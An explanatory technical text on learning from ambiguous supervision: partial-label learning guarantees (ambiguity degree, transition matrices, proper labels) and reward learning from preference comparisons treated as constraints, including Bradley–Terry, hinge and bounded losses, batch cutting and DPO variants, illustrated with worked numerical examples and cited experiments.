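Liu and Dietterich also have a version for captioned photographs, where all the faces in a photograph share one set of names. It requires that for any two people, some captions name the first and not the second. Let α be the smallest share of such captions for any pair, and let each photograph show r faces. They prove that η is at least α/r if a face's appearance depends only on whose face it is. For example, if α is 4% and each photograph shows two faces, η is at least 2%. Unlike γ, α can be estimated from the captions alone. But α is zero if two actors only ever appear together, with both names in the caption.

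### Inverting a known matrix

Elimination uses only the fact that a predicted label is or isn't in the set. A learner that knows how annotators choose their sets can also use how often each set appears. The relevant information is a matrix that gives, for each true label, the probability of each candidate set. Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021), in *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, give a two-label example in which γ is 1 and this matrix is nevertheless enough to recover the proportions of the true labels. A third label is easy to add:

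| Candidate set | If the truth is cat | If the truth is dog | If the truth is fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| {cat} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {dog} | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {dog, fox} | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every fox has "dog" in its candidate set, so γ is 1. A classifier that labels every fox "dog" is always consistent with the sets, so elimination cannot remove it.

Now suppose that, among photographs that look alike to the learner, 20% have the set {cat}, 30% have {dog} and 50% have {dog, fox}. Half of the dogs get the set {dog}, so dogs must make up 60% of the photographs. The other half of the dogs, 30% of the photographs, have {dog, fox}, so the other 20% with that set must be foxes. Cats make up the remaining 20%. The calculation works because the matrix is invertible, meaning that different proportions of true labels always produce different proportions of candidate sets.

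This recovers the proportion of each label but not the label of each photograph. A photograph from this group with the set {dog, fox} has a 60% chance of being a dog and a 40% chance of being a fox. But if the learner can tell dogs and foxes apart by their appearance, it can use the matrix to work out which are which. Ten similar photographs that all have the set {dog, fox} are very probably foxes, since ten dogs would all get that set only about one time in a thousand.

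γ can also be below 1 when the matrix has no inverse. Yoshida and colleagues give an example with four labels and the four sets {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Each true label produces each of the two sets containing it half the time, so γ is 0.5. An even mixture of labels 1 and 2 produces each set a quarter of the time, and so does an even mixture of labels 3 and 4, so no learner can distinguish the two mixtures. Elimination still works here if each input has only one possible true label. For example, an input whose label is always 1 gets the sets {1, 3} and {1, 4}, and only label 1 is in both. Yoshida and colleagues prove that with two or three labels, the matrix is invertible whenever γ is below 1 and the matrix is the same for all inputs.

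### What knowledge of the matrix buys

Inversion gives accurate results only if the matrix is accurate. Suppose annotators write just {dog} for 60% of dogs, but the learner believes they do so for 50%. With the same mixture of animals, 36% of photographs would have the set {dog} and 44% would have {dog, fox}. The learner would conclude that 72% are dogs and 8% are foxes, when the correct figures are 60% and 20%.

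Inversion also causes trouble in training. To make the average loss equal to the loss on true labels, the loss on the set {dog} has to be twice the loss for "dog" minus the loss for "fox". Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a flexible network can drive this difference towards minus infinity by giving "fox" a probability near zero on those examples. Yoshida and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on large raw scores. In their experiments, accuracy with the penalty matched or exceeded that of the existing remedies.

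The learner may know the matrix only roughly. In *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, Wang, Ning and Roth (2020) represent this partial knowledge as a collection of possible matrices, which may vary with the input and need not be invertible. Each label then has a family of possible distributions over candidate sets. Wang, Ning and Roth prove that, in the realizable case, learning succeeds if the families of different labels stay a minimum distance apart, a condition they call separation.

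For example, suppose annotators give dogs and foxes only the sets {dog} and {dog, fox}, and occasionally write {dog} for a fox by mistake. The learner knows that they write {dog} for between 30% and 70% of dogs and between 5% and 10% of foxes. These ranges don't overlap, so the learner can tell the two labels apart without knowing either rate exactly. If the range for foxes were 5% to 40%, a rate of 35% could belong to either animal. A learner that knows nothing about these rates must allow every possible matrix, and then a wrong label can always explain the data as well as the true one.

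This generality comes with a weaker guarantee. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples under the separation bound, compared with about twice as many under the elimination bound.

An engineer knows the matrix exactly only when they have designed the process that produces the ambiguity. The classic case is randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing questions. If each person privately randomises, giving their true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer otherwise, then 40% of people answering "yes" implies a true share of 30%, although nobody can be sure about any one respondent. Chen, Lyu and Tsang (2023), in *Adversary-Aware Partial Label Learning with Label Distillation*, apply a similar idea to candidate sets. They deliberately add wrong labels, called rivals, so that a thief learns less from a stolen dataset than the owner, who knows the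 probabilities used to add them. Even then, the owner knows only part of the matrix, because the method has to estimate the original annotators' ambiguity during training.

### Proper partial labels

A learner can also do without the numbers in the matrix if the candidate sets are proper, meaning that a set's probability does not depend on which member is true. Wu and colleagues write this condition as

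P(S, given x and y) = C(x, S) when y is in S, and 0 otherwise

where C can be any function of the input and the set. For the equally likely sets of *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning*, C is 1/(2^(K−1) − 1), where K is the number of labels. For ten labels that is 1/511, and γ is just under 0.5. If annotators instead name one wrong label at random and leave the rest as candidates, C is 1/(K − 1).

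Properness is useful because C cancels when the learner works out how likely each candidate is to be true. Wu and colleagues show that labels are proper exactly when each candidate's probability, given the set, is its ordinary probability divided by the sum of all the candidates' ordinary probabilities. For example, if 60% of similar photographs show dogs and 20% show foxes, then with proper labels a photograph with the set {dog, fox} has a 75% chance of showing a dog. Weighting each candidate's loss by its probability given the set gives, on average, the loss on the true labels. PRODEN uses the same weights, but has to take the ordinary probabilities from its own network.

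The candidate sets in the cat, dog and fox matrix are not proper, because {dog, fox} has probability 0.5 when the true label is dog and 1 when it is fox. The formula for proper sets would give a 75% chance of a dog, when the correct chance is 60%.

Properness also does not guarantee that the learner can find the true labels. The four-label example is proper, with C equal to 0.5 for every set. If the learner's initial estimate is an even mixture of labels 1 and 2, the formula puts all the weight on those two labels. The same happens with labels 3 and 4, and the data fit both estimates equally well. The theorem shows that the weighted loss is correct when the weights are correct, but whether training finds the correct weights depends on other conditions, such as small ambiguity or an invertible matrix.

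### Hard inputs

The conditions for most of these guarantees are easiest to meet when all photographs of a fox confuse annotators equally, but real people find some photographs more confusing than others. The definition of γ allows for this by taking the worst case over inputs as well as labels. One blurred photograph of a fox that makes everybody add "dog" is therefore enough to make γ equal 1 for the whole problem.

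A single consistent annotator is worse still. If the same person would always give the same set for the same photograph, each wrong label is in that set with probability 0 or 1, so γ is 1 if any set contains a wrong label. η can still make learning possible, because a classifier that gets the blurred foxes wrong may also make mistakes on photographs whose sets exclude its answer. The matrix methods do no better with hard inputs, since the learner would need a separate matrix for each one.

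Neural networks make the problem harder in practice. In *Reduction-Based Pseudo-Label Generation for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that the wrong labels annotators add to a photograph tend to be ones suggested by its visible features. A network learns those features too, so it readily fits the wrong label and then uses its mistaken predictions to choose between candidates.

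Qiao and colleagues assume that the two most likely labels are rarely close in probability, rather than limiting how often wrong labels appear. For each input, the margin is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the runner-up. Their assumption, known as the Tsybakov condition, is that the share of inputs with a margin of at most t is no more than C × t^λ for small t, where C and λ are positive constants. With C = 1 and λ = 2, at most 1% of inputs have a margin of 0.1 or less. A network with small errors can only choose the wrong label when the margin is small. If the probabilities are 0.5 for fox and 0.3 for dog, a network whose estimates are off by less than 0.1 will still rank fox first.

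The method trains an auxiliary network with several branches, each of which excludes one label. The branch that excludes "dog" cannot label a fox as a dog, so its predictions help with photographs where "dog" is the misleading candidate. The theory shows that such a branch is more likely than the main network to pick the best label, but only if the branch's probability estimates are accurate enough. The method also uses a validation set with true labels to learn how to combine the branches, so it needs some of the information that partial-label learning is supposed to do without.

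### Missing true labels and imperfect classes

Elimination is fragile if candidate sets sometimes omit the true label. If 1% of sets do, the perfect classifier remains after 397 examples with probability 0.99^397, or about 2%. The learner will almost certainly eliminate it, and may be left with no classifiers at all.

One fix is to choose the classifier whose predictions are least often missing from the candidate sets. Let ν be the largest probability, over all inputs, that the true label is missing. Where a classifier is wrong, its prediction is missing with probability at least 1 − γ, while the true label is missing with probability at most ν. If γ + ν is below 1, the perfect classifier's predictions are therefore missing least often in the long run. This condition roughly means that the true label is in the set more often than any particular wrong one.

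Counting contradictions is less reliable in the agnostic case, where H may not contain a perfect classifier. Suppose H contains only two classifiers. One is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the candidate sets contradict it every time it is wrong. The other is wrong on 15%, but the sets contradict it on only half of its errors. Their contradiction rates are 10% and 7.5%, so the learner picks the worse classifier. More data will not fix this, even though every set contains the true label and γ is only 0.5. Liu and Dietterich left both the agnostic case and missing true labels as open problems. The separation theorem addresses only missing labels, because it also assumes that H contains a perfect classifier.

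### Which assumptions can human annotators meet?

People can often meet the requirement that the set contain the true label if they know the labels and are asked to tick every one they can't rule out. Taking the union of several people's sets makes the true label less likely to be missing, but it also increases γ. Suppose each annotator omits the true label 10% of the time and includes a particular wrong label 30% of the time, independently of the others. With three annotators, the union omits the true label only 0.1% of the time but includes the wrong label 66% of the time, which roughly doubles the elimination bound. With ten, it includes the wrong label 97% of the time, and the bound is about 25 times as large as with one.

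Small ambiguity is plausible for a varied group of annotators but not for one person with fixed habits. Yoshida and colleagues give an example with three classes and two annotators, one who can only tell class 1 from the rest and one who can only tell class 2 from the rest. Either annotator alone can never tell the remaining two classes apart. If each labels a random half of the data, however, γ falls to 0.5 and the combined matrix is invertible. Recruiting people who make different distinctions is therefore more useful than recruiting people who confuse the same classes.

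Annotators can't be expected to know their own matrix. An engineer could estimate it by giving them some examples with known answers, but the estimate is only useful if they behave the same way on the rest of the data, including the hard inputs.

Properness is unlikely when annotators choose their own sets, because what they write usually depends on what they are looking at. It is easier to achieve if the engineer chooses the sets. For each photograph, a program could split the labels into two groups by tossing a coin for each label, then ask an annotator which group contains the right label. If annotators answer correctly, the resulting candidate sets are proper, always contain the true label, and have a γ of 0.5.

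However, someone who cannot tell a dog from a fox has to guess whenever the two are in different groups. That happens half the time, and half of those guesses are wrong. "Dog" and "fox" then each appear in 75% of this person's sets, whether the photograph shows a dog or a fox, so the sets carry no information about which it is.

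## Preference comparisons as cuts in the space of rewards

In the running example, an answer's reward is w × accuracy + (1 − w) × brevity, and the person's preference for A over B has already removed every weight w below 0.6.

The person now sees two more answers. C is perfectly accurate but extremely long, with scores (1.0, 0.0). D gives up some accuracy to be shorter, with scores (0.8, 0.5). Their rewards are

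r(C) = w

r(D) = 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.3w

and the difference r(D) − r(C) is 0.5 − 0.7w. The person prefers D, so w is below 5/7, or about 0.714. Together the two comparisons put w between 0.6 and 0.714. They have removed 89% of the line segment, although the person never said how much better either preferred answer was.

Each comparison cuts the segment at the weight where the two answers tie. With more features the cut becomes a flat surface in the space of weights, and with a neural network it becomes a curved one.

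### What Bradley–Terry does with the same comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model gives the two choices these probabilities, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and β is the scale factor for the person's reliability:

P(A over B) = σ(β(w − 0.6))

P(D over C) = σ(β(0.5 − 0.7w))

Maximum likelihood picks the w that maximizes the product of the two comparisons' probabilities. With β = 1, it picks w = 1, which contradicts the second comparison because C is then worth 1 and D only 0.8. With β = 10, it picks w of about 0.68, which agrees with both comparisons.

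| β | w | P(A over B) | P(D over C) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.450 | 0.270 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.386 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.117 |

When β is 1, all the probabilities are close to one half, where the logarithm of a probability rises almost linearly with the reward difference. Maximising the likelihood is then nearly the same as maximising the sum of the two differences, (w − 0.6) + (0.5 − 0.7w) = 0.3w − 0.1. This sum keeps rising until w reaches 1, because the gain on the first comparison is larger than the loss on the second. When β is 10, the relationship is no longer close to linear. Raising w beyond 0.68 adds little to the log-probability of the first choice, which is already likely under the model, and takes more away from that of the second.

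Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state an assumption that explains these numbers. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two rewards before comparing them, and the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. With β = 1, that distribution has a standard deviation of 1.8, while no two answers in the running example can differ in reward by more than 1. A person with w = 0.7 and biases that large would prefer A to B 52.5% of the time and D to C 50.2% of the time, so two comparisons from that person give almost no information about w. To estimate w with a standard error of 0.05, the learner would need about a thousand comparisons of each pair.

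The example therefore doesn't prove that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If β is 1, then w = 1 is a poor estimate from very poor data, and more answers will correct it. An ordinary reward model, unlike this one, can also learn the scale, because a neural network can multiply all its scores by a constant. If the learner here could choose β as well as w, it would raise β without limit, because the two comparisons are consistent, and w would approach 0.647, where the two reward differences are equal.

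With bounded rewards and a fixed scale, the most likely reward function can contradict a comparison that other functions in the class satisfy. In this example, that happens whenever β is below about 5.4. The interval from 0.6 to 0.714 is the same for every β, but it depends on both answers being true.

### A loss that asks only for the right order

Nobody can write down the feasible set of a large neural network as an interval, so to train one on constraints an engineer needs a loss. The infimum loss provides it. Suppose "preferred" means only that the probability p which the model gives to the person's choice should be at least 1/2. The label then permits every distribution in which the preferred answer has a probability q of 1/2 or more, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction and the nearest of these:

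L(p) = the smallest value, over q ≥ 1/2, of q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If p is 1/2 or more, q can equal p and the loss is zero. If p is less than 1/2, the divergence grows as q moves up from p, so the nearest permitted value is q = 1/2. Substituting it gives

L(p) = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

The table compares this constraint loss with the usual −ln p. The last two columns give minus the slope of each loss, which is how strongly a training step increases the reward difference between the preferred answer and the other one.

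| p | −ln p | Constraint loss | Push from −ln p | Push from constraint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.61 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

At p = 0.8 the model already ranks the answers correctly, so the constraint loss does not change it, while the usual loss keeps widening the gap between the answers. At p = 0.2 both losses correct the model, but the constraint loss corrects it less strongly because it pushes the model only toward a tie, not toward certainty. In the running example, the constraint loss is zero for every w from 0.6 to 0.714, so it does not favor any of these weights over the others.

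If training aims only for a tie, a network that gives every answer the same score has zero constraint loss, just as no demonstration rules out a reward function that does the same. The running example doesn't show this problem. The usual remedy is a margin, which requires the preferred answer to score at least some amount m higher than the other. The simplest such loss is the hinge loss, max(0, m − d), where d is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other. It decreases linearly until d reaches m and is zero from then on.

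Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that the logistic loss, −ln σ(d), also needs a margin to come with a guarantee. Their argument uses two answers so similar that no network in the class can score them more than, say, 0.01 apart. The best possible loss on that pair is 0.688. A network that gives every answer a score of zero has a loss of 0.693, almost as good, but does not rank the pair correctly. A loss close to the best possible therefore does not guarantee a correct ranking. This is a worst case, in which all the data consist of one such pair, and it does not mean that ordinary reward models fail.

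They also show that a margin amounts to a set of constraints with slack. The learner requires d ≥ m − ξ for each comparison, where ξ is that comparison's shortfall, and minimises a penalty on the shortfalls. But requiring a margin assumes more than the person said, since someone who slightly prefers one of two near-synonyms has not said that it is better by m. Mohri and Zhong therefore make the margin proportional to how much the two answers differ in meaning.

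### Does the constraint reading waste information?

Hard cuts discard strength of preference. Someone who finds D much better than C gives the learner the same inequality as someone who finds D only slightly better. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that reward models in general should capture how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better, and that models that ignore the size of the difference may overfit, particularly on noisy data.

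There is some evidence that the strength of a preference matters. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared models trained on two versions of the HelpSteer2 dataset, one with ratings and one with preferences. Models trained by regression on the ratings beat Bradley–Terry models trained on the preferences by a large margin. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the preference version leaves out pairs that annotators found indistinguishable. Earlier work had also found the two methods about equal on models of roughly 70 billion parameters.

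However, the method that lost in that experiment was Bradley–Terry, not a constraint method. A single click doesn't show how strong a preference is, whichever loss the engineer uses. The split among many votes on the same pair does, but Sun and colleagues point out that in typical language-model data people compare each answer with another only once. The exact reward gaps in a model fitted to such data therefore come from the assumed logistic curve and from what the network has learned on other pairs.

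Comparisons of other pairs can also reveal the size of a reward difference without any such curve. In the running example, r(A) − r(B) is w − 0.6, so once a comparison of C and D shows that w is below 0.714, A can be better than B by at most 0.114. This works because the rewards of all the answers depend on one weight, and it works less well the more flexible the reward class is. If the annotator reports how much better an answer is, the learner can require a larger reward gap, although *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the simpler practice of multiplying the loss by 1, 3 or 10 according to the reported grade.

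A second reply is that the learner may need only the order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model is good enough if it preserves the true ranking, since it is used to pick out good answers. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a version of this. If a reward function ranks all answers correctly, however wrong the sizes of its rewards, then training a language model to maximise it, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, produces a model that scores higher under the true reward than the starting model did.

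Scoring higher than the starting model is a weak test, though, and order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 9 and 10, and a system can either take the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin between the best and the worst. It should take the middle outcome, because the coin toss is worth only 5 on average. With learned rewards of 0, 1 and 10, which have the same order, it would toss the coin. The objection therefore has some force when a system must weigh risks, and rather less when it only has to choose the best of several finished answers.

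### One false answer

People misread questions and click the wrong button. Suppose the person sees E, which is as short as possible and entirely inaccurate, with scores (0, 1), and F, which has the same scores as C, (1, 0). The difference r(E) − r(F) is 1 − 2w. If the person's true weight is 0.7, as in an earlier example, F is better by 0.4, but the person selects E by mistake. The learner then adds the constraint that w is below 0.5. The feasible set already contained only weights above 0.6, so it is now empty.

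The learner can still count how many comparisons each weight satisfies:

| w | A over B | D over C | E over F | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.714 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 0.714 to 1 | yes | no | no | 1 |

If the learner allows for one mistake and keeps every weight that satisfies two of the three comparisons, two intervals remain, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.6 to 0.714. The second contains the true weight, but the learner can't determine this from the three answers. Allowing for a mistake also makes the remaining set more than five times as wide as it was before the false answer.

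Adding up losses gives a worse result than counting satisfied comparisons. The false answer moves the Bradley–Terry fit from w = 0.68 to w = 0.47 with β = 10, and from w = 1 to w = 0 with β = 1. The constraint loss does no better, since its minimum with either scale is at about w = 0.52, which satisfies only one of the three comparisons. The false answer has so much influence because E and F are opposites. Changing w alters the difference between them twice as fast as it alters the difference between A and B, and a sum of losses, unlike a count, gives more weight to the comparison that is more sensitive to w.

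### Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, turn this kind of counting into an algorithm for robots, with neural networks as reward functions. The person watches two short stretches of simulated movement and says which is better. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sample several reward networks (16 in the main experiments) from those that survive all the earlier cuts.
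2. Use them to generate movements, find pairs that the sampled networks disagree about, and ask the person about a batch of these pairs, usually ten.
3. Remove the reward functions that contradict too many answers in the batch, and return to step 1.

Disagreement matters in step 2 because the answers to many questions would rule out no weights. After the first two comparisons in the running example, all the remaining weights give the same answer about a pair that ties at 0.8. Asking about a pair that ties at 0.657, the middle of the interval, removes half of the remaining weights whatever the person says. Six questions that each halve the current interval would reduce its width from 0.114 to about 0.002.

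The algorithm measures disagreement with the score 4ab/M², where M is the number of sampled networks, a is the number that rank the first movement higher and b is the number that rank the second higher. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the networks agree. Xie and colleagues asked only about pairs that scored above 0.75, so with 16 networks at least five had to be in the minority.

Step 3 uses what they call a voting function. For a reward function θ, V(θ) is the number of answers in the batch that θ agrees with. If every answer is true, the algorithm can insist on V(θ) = N, where N is the batch size, and this gives the ordinary feasible set. A single false answer then removes the true reward for good. The conservative cut instead keeps every θ with

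V(θ) ≥ (1 − γ)N, rounded down

where γ is the conservativeness level, the largest share of false answers that the engineer expects in any batch. (This γ has nothing to do with the ambiguity degree.) With N = 10 and γ = 0.2, a reward function survives if it agrees with at least eight answers. With N = 3 and γ = 1/3 it needs two, as in the running example. If no batch contains more false answers than γ allows for, the true reward agrees with all the true ones and always survives.

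A second batch can remove the wrong interval. Suppose the next three pairs all tie at w = 0.55. If a person with a weight of 0.7 answers at least two correctly, only weights above 0.55 remain. Combined with the first batch's result, this returns the learner to the interval from 0.6 to 0.714.

Until that happens, the learner should be careful about acting. Xie and colleagues' system plans its movements using the average of the sampled reward networks. If the samples in the running example were spread evenly over the two surviving intervals, their average weight would be 0.33, because the wrong interval is larger. A system using that weight would choose B over A, even though the true weight lies in one of the surviving intervals.

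### How many questions does it take?

Xie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of questions K for the case in which every answer is true. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward disagrees with the person on at most a share ε of comparisons once K reaches the order of

ζ × (d ln ζ + ln(ln(1/ε)/δ)) × ln(1/ε)

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the two-label counterpart of the Natarajan dimension, and ζ is the disagreement coefficient. For each ρ, take all the reward functions that differ from the person on at most a share ρ of comparisons, and find the share of comparisons on which these functions disagree with one another. The coefficient ζ is the largest value, over all ρ, of this second share divided by ρ. In the running example ζ is at most 2, because a weight slightly above the true one and a weight slightly below it are each wrong on a share ρ of comparisons,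 so they disagree with each other on a share 2ρ.

The number of questions grows with ln(1/ε), so reducing errors from 10% to 1% roughly doubles it. Under the standard bound, the number grows at least tenfold for a learner that takes comparisons at random. Halving the interval gives the same saving. The saving disappears if ζ is very large, which happens when nearly correct reward functions still disagree about many comparisons. Xie and colleagues do not extend the proof to false answers. Their conservative cut keeps the true reward in the set but removes less with each batch, and they expect it to need more questions.

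In practice, the algorithm also departs from the theory. No one can search the whole space of neural networks for survivors, so the program starts from many networks and adjusts each to satisfy the votes, using a smooth curve in place of the yes-or-no count. It then discards the networks that fail the exact test and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the ones that pass. Nothing ensures that these samples represent the surviving set fairly.

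### How well it worked in simulation

Xie and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, using a program in place of the person to rank movements by a known reward. They flipped some of the program's answers in each batch. The baseline used the reward-learning part of PEBBLE, an earlier method that trains networks with the Bradley–Terry loss. Both methods used the same planner and collected comparisons in much the same way. The table gives the average true reward of the resulting behaviour over five runs, with the standard deviation. "Perfect reward" is the score when the planner uses the true reward.

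| Task (perfect reward) | False answers | Baseline | Batch cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (148.6) | 0% | 143.3 ± 8.3 | 137.8 ± 7.9 |
| | 10% | 101.4 ± 39.2 | 137.0 ± 8.5 |
| | 20% | 52.3 ± 26.8 | 130.7 ± 2.0 |
| | 30% | 42.8 ± 23.3 | 111.3 ± 16.8 |
| Walker (472.9) | 0% | 444.4 ± 13.4 | 459.4 ± 3.9 |
| | 10% | 421.2 ± 20.6 | 441.4 ± 15.0 |
| | 20% | 401.8 ± 37.6 | 447.1 ± 14.4 |
| | 30% | 277.0 ± 62.3 | 417.2 ± 12.3 |
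| Humanoid (210.1) | 0% | 107.0 ± 28.6 | 134.7 ± 30.5 |
| | 10% | 85.6 ± 25.9 | 148.0 ± 14.9 |
| | 20% | 84.2 ± 15.2 | 117.9 ± 19.9 |
| | 30% | 69.3 ± 12.0 | 106.5 ± 27.0 |

In Cartpole, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. When all the answers were true, the two methods did about equally well. When 30% of the answers were false, the baseline lost 70% of its score and batch cutting lost 19%. The pattern was similar for Walker, a two-legged figure that has to walk forward. On Humanoid, a figure that has to stand up from lying down, neither method came near the perfect-reward score, and batch cutting was ahead even when every answer was true.

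These differences are large, but the design favoured the new method, partly because γ was set to the true rate of false answers, which no engineer would know in practice. An ablation on Walker suggests that the exact value is not critical, and that overestimating the error rate is much safer than assuming people never make mistakes. With 20% false answers, setting γ to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero sharply reduced performance.

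The guarantee also requires false answers to be spread evenly across the batches, and people's mistakes would not be. If someone answers wrongly 20% of the time, independently on each question, 32% of batches of ten will contain more than two mistakes. The true reward then has only about a 2% chance of surviving ten batches with γ = 0.2. Larger batches would help because the share of mistakes varies less between them, though in the Walker ablation, performance was similar with batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20.

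It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from treating answers as constraints, because the two methods differ in other ways. Batch cutting averaged 16 networks, while the baseline averaged 3. Batch cutting also replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth sigmoid, so a comparison can contribute at most one vote however badly a network contradicts it, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss has no such limit. A Bradley–Terry baseline with 16 networks and a capped loss would have separated these explanations.

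### Capped losses and flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on the cap. They made 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, with the larger digit usually preferred, and flipped some of the labels. They then trained networks with different losses and measured how often each network ranked new pairs correctly, in percent:

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
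|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The hinge loss is zero for pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide enough margin, as it should be if comparisons are treated as constraints, but it was no more robust than the logistic loss. Two bounded losses did much better: the ramp loss, which is a hinge loss with a maximum value, and the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(d)), which never exceeds 1.

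The theory explains why. The sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric, meaning that ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is always the same constant K. If a share ε of the labels are flipped, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + εK

As long as ε is below one half, this is the loss on correct labels, scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the same reward function minimises both. The constraint loss derived above lacks this property. It rises from 1.8 to 4.3 as d falls from −5 to −10, while the sigmoid loss stays just below 1. A few false comparisons with strongly negative d can therefore dominate the total constraint loss.

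The result also held when Nishimori and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a standard set of preference data. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss won 60.7% of the time, while the one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the logistic loss, won 55.5%. The sigmoid loss was also ahead with no labels flipped, by 63.3% to 60.3%. But the proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label, and real annotators are more likely to confuse answers that are close in quality.

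The exact-target reading can also allow for false labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry probability p and uses 2p − 1 to measure how well the model's prediction matches the annotator's choice. A value near −1 means that the model gives that choice a probability near 0, which suggests that either the model or the annotator is wrong.

### Margins in language models

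Several experiments since 2025 have compared the logistic loss with losses that have no further effect once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO's logistic loss as a smooth approximation to a hinge loss, which is of this second kind, with β controlling how close the approximation is.

The inequality that DPO imposes on rewards does not require the model to produce the preferred answer more often than the rejected one. In DPO, an answer's reward increases with the ratio of its probability after training to its probability under the starting model. Suppose the starting model produces the rejected answer ten times as often as the preferred one, and training brings this down to three times. The preferred answer now has the higher reward, which would satisfy a hard constraint on the rewards, even though the model still produces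 the rejected answer more often.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, ran the most direct comparison. They started from SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per word fragment and requires a margin, and replaced its logistic loss with a hinge. The hinge is the limit of SimPO's loss as β grows, and SimPO itself improved as they raised β from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judging model preferred to a reference model's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for length:

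| Model | DPO (logistic) | SLiC-HF (hinge) | SimPO (logistic) | RePO (hinge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 40.2 | 26.9 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 20.3 | 24.1 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B, newer data | 48.2 | 33.9 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 70.4 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.6 |

The hinge loss beat the logistic loss in all four settings, by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. But SLiC-HF, an older method that also uses a hinge, did worse than DPO in three of the four, so other design choices can matter far more than the shape of the loss. At one point in RePO's training, 58% of the pairs had no effect because they already met the margin. Performance depended heavily on the size of the margin and fell when it was too large or too small.

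Wu and colleagues also tried RePO++, a version closer to the constraint loss, which keeps the logistic curve below the margin and is flat above it. Adding it to DPO raised the score from 48.2 to 50.8 on the newer Llama setting and from 70.4 to 71.8 on Gemma. In that Llama setting, a reward model rather than people ranked the training answers, so the result is only weak evidence of how people's mistakes would affect the method.

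The advantage almost vanished on a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, found that DPO with a hinge won 34.60% of the time on the first version of AlpacaEval, against 34.41% for ordinary DPO, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. They also tested a hinge in APO-zero, a method that adjusts the two answers' probabilities separately, where it gained 2.0 points. In that experiment, the small model rarely reached the margin when β was low, so the hinge never switched off and behaved much like the logistic loss. With a high β, it switched off so early that the model stopped learning.

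In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) report better results than DPO and SimPO with a loss that is exactly zero once the preferred answer leads the rejected one by a large enough margin. They also added a term that keeps the preferred answer probable and another that stops the rejected answer's probability from collapsing, so we can't credit the improvement to the margin alone.

In Mohri and Zhong's experiments, a steeper loss than any of these worked best. The experiments required a margin of 1 on human preference data from the AI company Anthropic. The logistic loss reached 71.6% accuracy, a squared loss 94.5%, and a cubic hinge, which penalises large violations very heavily, 99.7%. Reproducing 99.7% of the comparisons is desirable if all of them are true, but if some are mistaken, the network has learned most of the mistakes too.

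Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that bounded losses may resist false labels but give weaker guarantees when a network has limited capacity to separate answers. Treating a comparison as a constraint does not settle how to penalise violations, so an engineer should choose a steep penalty if they trust the annotators and a capped one if they don't.

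## Demonstrations when many answers are correct

Unlike a comparison, a demonstration gives the learner a single good answer. If a teacher writes out a solution to a mathematics problem, the learner knows that this solution is good, but not which other solutions are just as good and which are wrong.

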